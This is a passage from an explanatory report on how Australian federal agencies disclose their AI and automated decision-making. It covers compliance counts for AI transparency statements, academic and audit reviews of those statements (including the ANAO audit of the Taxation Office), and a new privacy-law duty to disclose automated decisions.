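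| Law enforcement, intelligence and security | Predictive cargo and security models | Home Affairs, in the APS AI Tracker, March 2026 | Human review of decisions affecting individuals |
| Law enforcement, intelligence and security | Object recognition | Federal Police, in the APS AI Tracker, October 2026 | A person reviews outputs before use |

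## What did outside checks of the statements find?

Researchers, journalists and official reviewers found that many AI transparency statements were hard to find in 2025 and that some told readers very little. They also found uses of AI and automated decision-making that agencies had not mentioned. Most worked from public websites and released documents, so they could judge how much agencies disclosed but rarely whether it was accurate. The National Audit Office examined internal records, but only at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO).

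### How many agencies complied?

Information Age reported that 55 agencies met the deadline of 28 February 2025. That is consistent with King & Wood Mallesons' figure of 60% if the policy applied to about 92 agencies.

Six months later, three researchers at the University of Sydney went looking for the statements. Kimberlee Weatherall, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Alexandra Sinclair did the work for the ADM+S Centre, a national research centre on automated decision-making. They ran two searches:

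1. A program searched Google for government pages with "AI transparency statement" or similar words in the title, as a technically skilled member of the public might.
2. The researchers then went through the websites of individual government bodies, first with a program and then by hand, and found 101 links to statements.

In October, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) published early results in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, reporting that only 29 of 224 agencies had statements that were easy to identify. They put overall compliance at around 45%, but warned that the 224 included defence, intelligence and corporate bodies that did not have to publish statements. Two opposition politicians, Hawke and Paterson, left out that warning in *Labor's Secrecy Culture Extends to AI*, where they told the public that the policy bound all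 federal agencies and that fewer than half had complied.

The figure of 29 seems to be low partly because of the program used. The full study, published in February 2026, shows that the first version extracted the text of 29 statements, while a refined version that collected links returned 110. Even so, the researchers found very few statements linked from a website's main menu, where the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) recommends putting them.

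After the October article, the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 agencies that it considered bound by the policy and fully compliant. The researchers used the list to find statements they had missed, and their final collection held 110. But the list also included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers couldn't find a website or a statement for that agency.

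The published compliance rates differ mainly because each count starts from a different list of agencies:

| Count | Bodies considered | Statements | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 224, including many not bound | 101 | 45% |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 174 | 101 | 58% |
| DTA list given to the Sydney researchers, November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
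| Digital Transformation Agency, March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% |

The Sydney researchers also named 30 bodies that the policy might bind but for which they could find no statement. According to *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026), the DTA considers some of these out of scope. That seems right for several of them. The Reserve Bank, the National Gallery and the National Disability Insurance Agency are corporate Commonwealth entities, which the policy only encourages to publish statements. So is the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which the researchers gave as an example of a body that should be bound.

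Other cases are less clear. The Takeovers Panel and the Remuneration Tribunal, for instance, are small bodies that rely on larger agencies for support, so those agencies' statements might cover them. The workers' compensation commission that shares Comcare's systems was also among the 30 and has since published a statement.

The DTA's claim of full compliance is therefore plausible for the agencies on its own list, except the defunct health agency.

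### Statements that comply but tell readers little

One member of the Sydney team read all 110 statements. The ADM+S Centre reported that:

- 14 agencies said they did not use AI, and another five left it unclear;
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the Standard's wording on how AI affects the public;
- 14 did not address human oversight, including seven that used AI;
- 11 did not say they had appointed an accountable official, including eight that used AI.

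Treasury was one of the 19. It said it did not use AI in ways that let the public interact with it directly, or that significantly affected them, "without human intervention". This could mean any of three things:

- the public never deals with Treasury's AI;
- the AI affects people, but not significantly;
- the AI affects people significantly, but an official is involved.

The sentence answered the Standard's question, but a reader could not tell which of these was true. The researchers blamed this on the Standard, which had combined separate questions about interaction, impact and human review.

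The reviewers were harder on agencies that did not address human oversight, and regarded the omission as a breach of the Standard. That is debatable, because the Standard asked agencies to classify uses that reached the public without human review, and an agency with no such uses might have thought it had nothing to report.

Some agencies were vague in other ways. The Australian Federal Police said it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who might commit a crime. By June 2026 it had published its list of six AI capabilities. Other agencies said they were only trialling AI and would give details later, although the Standard makes no exception for trials.

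The count of 14 agencies without AI is also out of date. In October 2026, the Information Commissioner's office dropped its claim to use no AI. The disability services regulator had done the same in February, according to the APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*. The regulator disclosed that it used Copilot Chat and that its contact centre used AI to transcribe calls and analyse customers' sentiment. It also planned to have a language model annotate complaints and incident reports.

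The DTA has since made two changes that the researchers recommended: the central register and the separate items on interaction and impact. It's unclear whether the study influenced either change. The DTA has not adopted three of their other proposals: a separate item on decisions that AI makes without human intervention, a basic check that each statement is informative, and public lists of use cases.

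### Short but difficult to read

A second study, led by CSIRO, measured the language and contents of 101 statements. Pan and colleagues found a median length of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for the privacy policies of 50 popular mobile apps. But the statements were about as hard to read as the policies. Both scored at a level that usually requires some college education, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

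The Standard requires plain language, so the researchers used the language model GPT-5 to score each statement on four aspects of it. The average score was 1.55 out of 4. Every statement passed on inclusive language, but only 5% passed on avoiding jargon and none passed on simple words. The scoring seems to have been strict, since the examples of bureaucratic wording included "assess" and "prepare". A sample of 50 other government documents averaged only slightly higher, at 1.84, so the problem is not limited to AI transparency statements.

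The researchers also sorted the statements' 2,923 sentences by topic. Every statement covered compliance with rules, but only 74% addressed how AI affects the public. On average, a statement had about eight passages on compliance and fewer than two on public impact. The 74% may overstate coverage, because the researchers accepted "no AI use" as an answer on each topic.

### Human oversight and rules-based systems

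Pan and colleagues argue that agencies promise human oversight without describing how it works. Services Australia, for example, says that a human makes final decisions. Readers also need to know what that person checks and how often they overrule the AI, because an official who approves each recommendation in ten seconds is a much weaker safeguard than one who studies the file.

This criticism still applies to most of the promises in the statements, but some agencies now give more detail. The ATO explains what its investigators see when they review a myID account, and Veterans' Affairs says that officials read the evidence themselves. Neither description shows how often staff disagree with the AI, which would be better evidence that the review is more than a formality.

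The researchers' other main argument concerns rules-based systems, which the ATO and other agencies do not count as AI. They point out that an expert may write the rules, or an agency may derive them from data.

Suppose an agency trains a model on past audits and finds that expense claims from one occupation are often wrong when they exceed a certain amount. A programmer then writes that amount into an ordinary if-then rule. The agency may not count the system as AI, but if earlier auditors had unfairly singled out that occupation, the rule would repeat their bias.

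The gap is real, but probably narrower than the researchers suggest. It arises when someone rewrites what a trained model learned as ordinary rules, and the researchers do not identify an agency that has done this. They describe the gap as covering models that an agency has "frozen into static rules", but a trained model that has stopped learning is still AI under the official definition, which allows systems to differ in how much they adapt after deployment. An agency that runs a fixed model should therefore still declare it.

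The two studies also differ on what the statements are for. Pan and colleagues see them as a tool of organisational accountability that shows who is responsible for AI and which rules an agency follows. On this view, the lack of technical detail is not a failure, because the statements were never designed to support a technical audit, but the systems still need separate testing. The Sydney researchers judge the statements by the government's stated aim of building public trust and conclude that they fall short.

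Both views are reasonable, but the second matters more to people affected by a decision. They need to know that a model was involved, though they don't need its code. Many statements don't include this information about the model's involvement.

### What journalists found in other documents

In March 2025 Information Age compared the first statements with other public records. The Department of Home Affairs did not explain in its statement whether it used AI to prioritise visa cases involving an applicant's character. But documents released under freedom of information law had already confirmed that it used AI to look for signs of fraud in visa applicants' supporting papers.

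Lucy Poole, the DTA official in charge of the policy, replied that agencies only had to give "an overview of their intended AI use". She said their responses would help build public trust and confidence. She described the requirement accurately but did not address the critics' view that an overview was not enough.

Information Age also noted that the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) had no statement. The NDIA funds support for people with disability and, as a corporate entity, does not have to publish one. It had recently sought software to "accurately predict support needs" and told suppliers they could propose AI.

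The NDIA still does not seem to have published a statement. The Digital Transformation Agency register lists four voluntary publishers in the health and disability portfolio, and the NDIA is not among them. (The disability regulator that dropped its "no AI" claim is a separate body.)

Most of what the public knows about the NDIA's AI comes from freedom of information requests. In response to one, the NDIA released *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Generative AI, and Machine Learning* (2024), an interim policy for its staff. Taylor and Lyons (2025) reported in *Government using machine learning to help create draft plans for NDIS participants* that other documents showed staff used machine learning to help create draft support plans. These plans affect people's lives far more than most of the office work that other agencies declare.

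### The audit of the Taxation Office

The most detailed outside check is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The auditors reported on 24 February 2025, four days before the ATO published its first statement, so they were not checking the statement itself. However, they examined many of the same activities.

The auditors examined only the ATO and found that it had 43 AI models in use on 14 May 2024. This figure covers only models that the ATO had built itself, and excludes any still in development. Information Age wrongly described the 43 as systems that the ATO "operates, or is developing", and wrongly reported that the audit had compared the ATO with 19 other agencies.

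The ANAO rated the ATO's arrangements for adopting AI as "partly effective". Its main findings were:

- In August 2024, 74% of the models in use did not have the completed ethics assessment that the ATO's own rules required.
- The ATO had no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models it had deployed since July 2023, apart from some monitoring of its models for work-related expenses.
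- The ATO lacked a sufficient central view of where it used AI.

The last finding matters for transparency because an agency cannot fully disclose AI it has not kept track of. The ATO agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026.

The audit also shows that a statement can leave out a lot and still meet the Standard. The ATO's February 2026 statement gives three worked examples of AI, but the agency had 43 models of its own in 2024. The auditors looked at how the ATO managed its models but did not test how well they worked. The ANAO said it was still developing the ability to do more technical audits.

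### Automated decisions without AI

In a review published in January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) looked beyond AI to automated decision-making. It identified 23 agencies that had legal authority to use automated decision-making, and checked whether a member of the public could find out from simple searches of each agency's website if the agency actually used it.

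Only four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions: the ATO, Services Australia, Veterans' Affairs and the health department. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions.

Four out of 23 is not a compliance rate, because an agency may have the power to automate decisions without using it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies. It searched outside sources instead, and concluded that two more agencies probably automated decisions without saying so. (Its detailed results seem to show three.)

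One OAIC case study shows why an AI transparency statement is not enough to tell people about automation. A regulator stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC then found, in a document explaining the regulator's legislation, that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator is not AI, but businesses reading it would not learn about the automated calculation.

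The OAIC considers that freedom of information law already requires agencies to publish this kind of information. It recommended that they list the decisions they automate and say what technology they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning".

### The new duty under privacy law

A legal duty to disclose automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026. OAIC's *Consultation on guidance for transparency in automated decision making* explains that it applies to government agencies and private organisations covered by the Privacy Act. Broadly, an organisation must add information to its privacy policy if:

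- it has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one;
- the decision could significantly affect a person's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then state the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it helps a person make, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*.

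HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the duty covers ordinary software as well as AI, even where a person makes the final decision, so it would probably cover a calculation like the one behind Robodebt. It should also apply to the NDIA if the machine learning behind its draft plans is closely enough related to its decisions.

The duty covers only decisions about individuals, so the regulator in the OAIC's case study might not have to disclose automated fees for businesses. Agencies must disclose only the kinds of information and decisions involved, so they need not name their systems, publish the systems' rules or report their error rates.

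The privacy duty is part of an enforceable law, whereas the AI policy carries no penalties. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first use of its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices. The Attorney-General is also leading the government's work on broader rules for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The royal commission into Robodebt had recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and open the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts.
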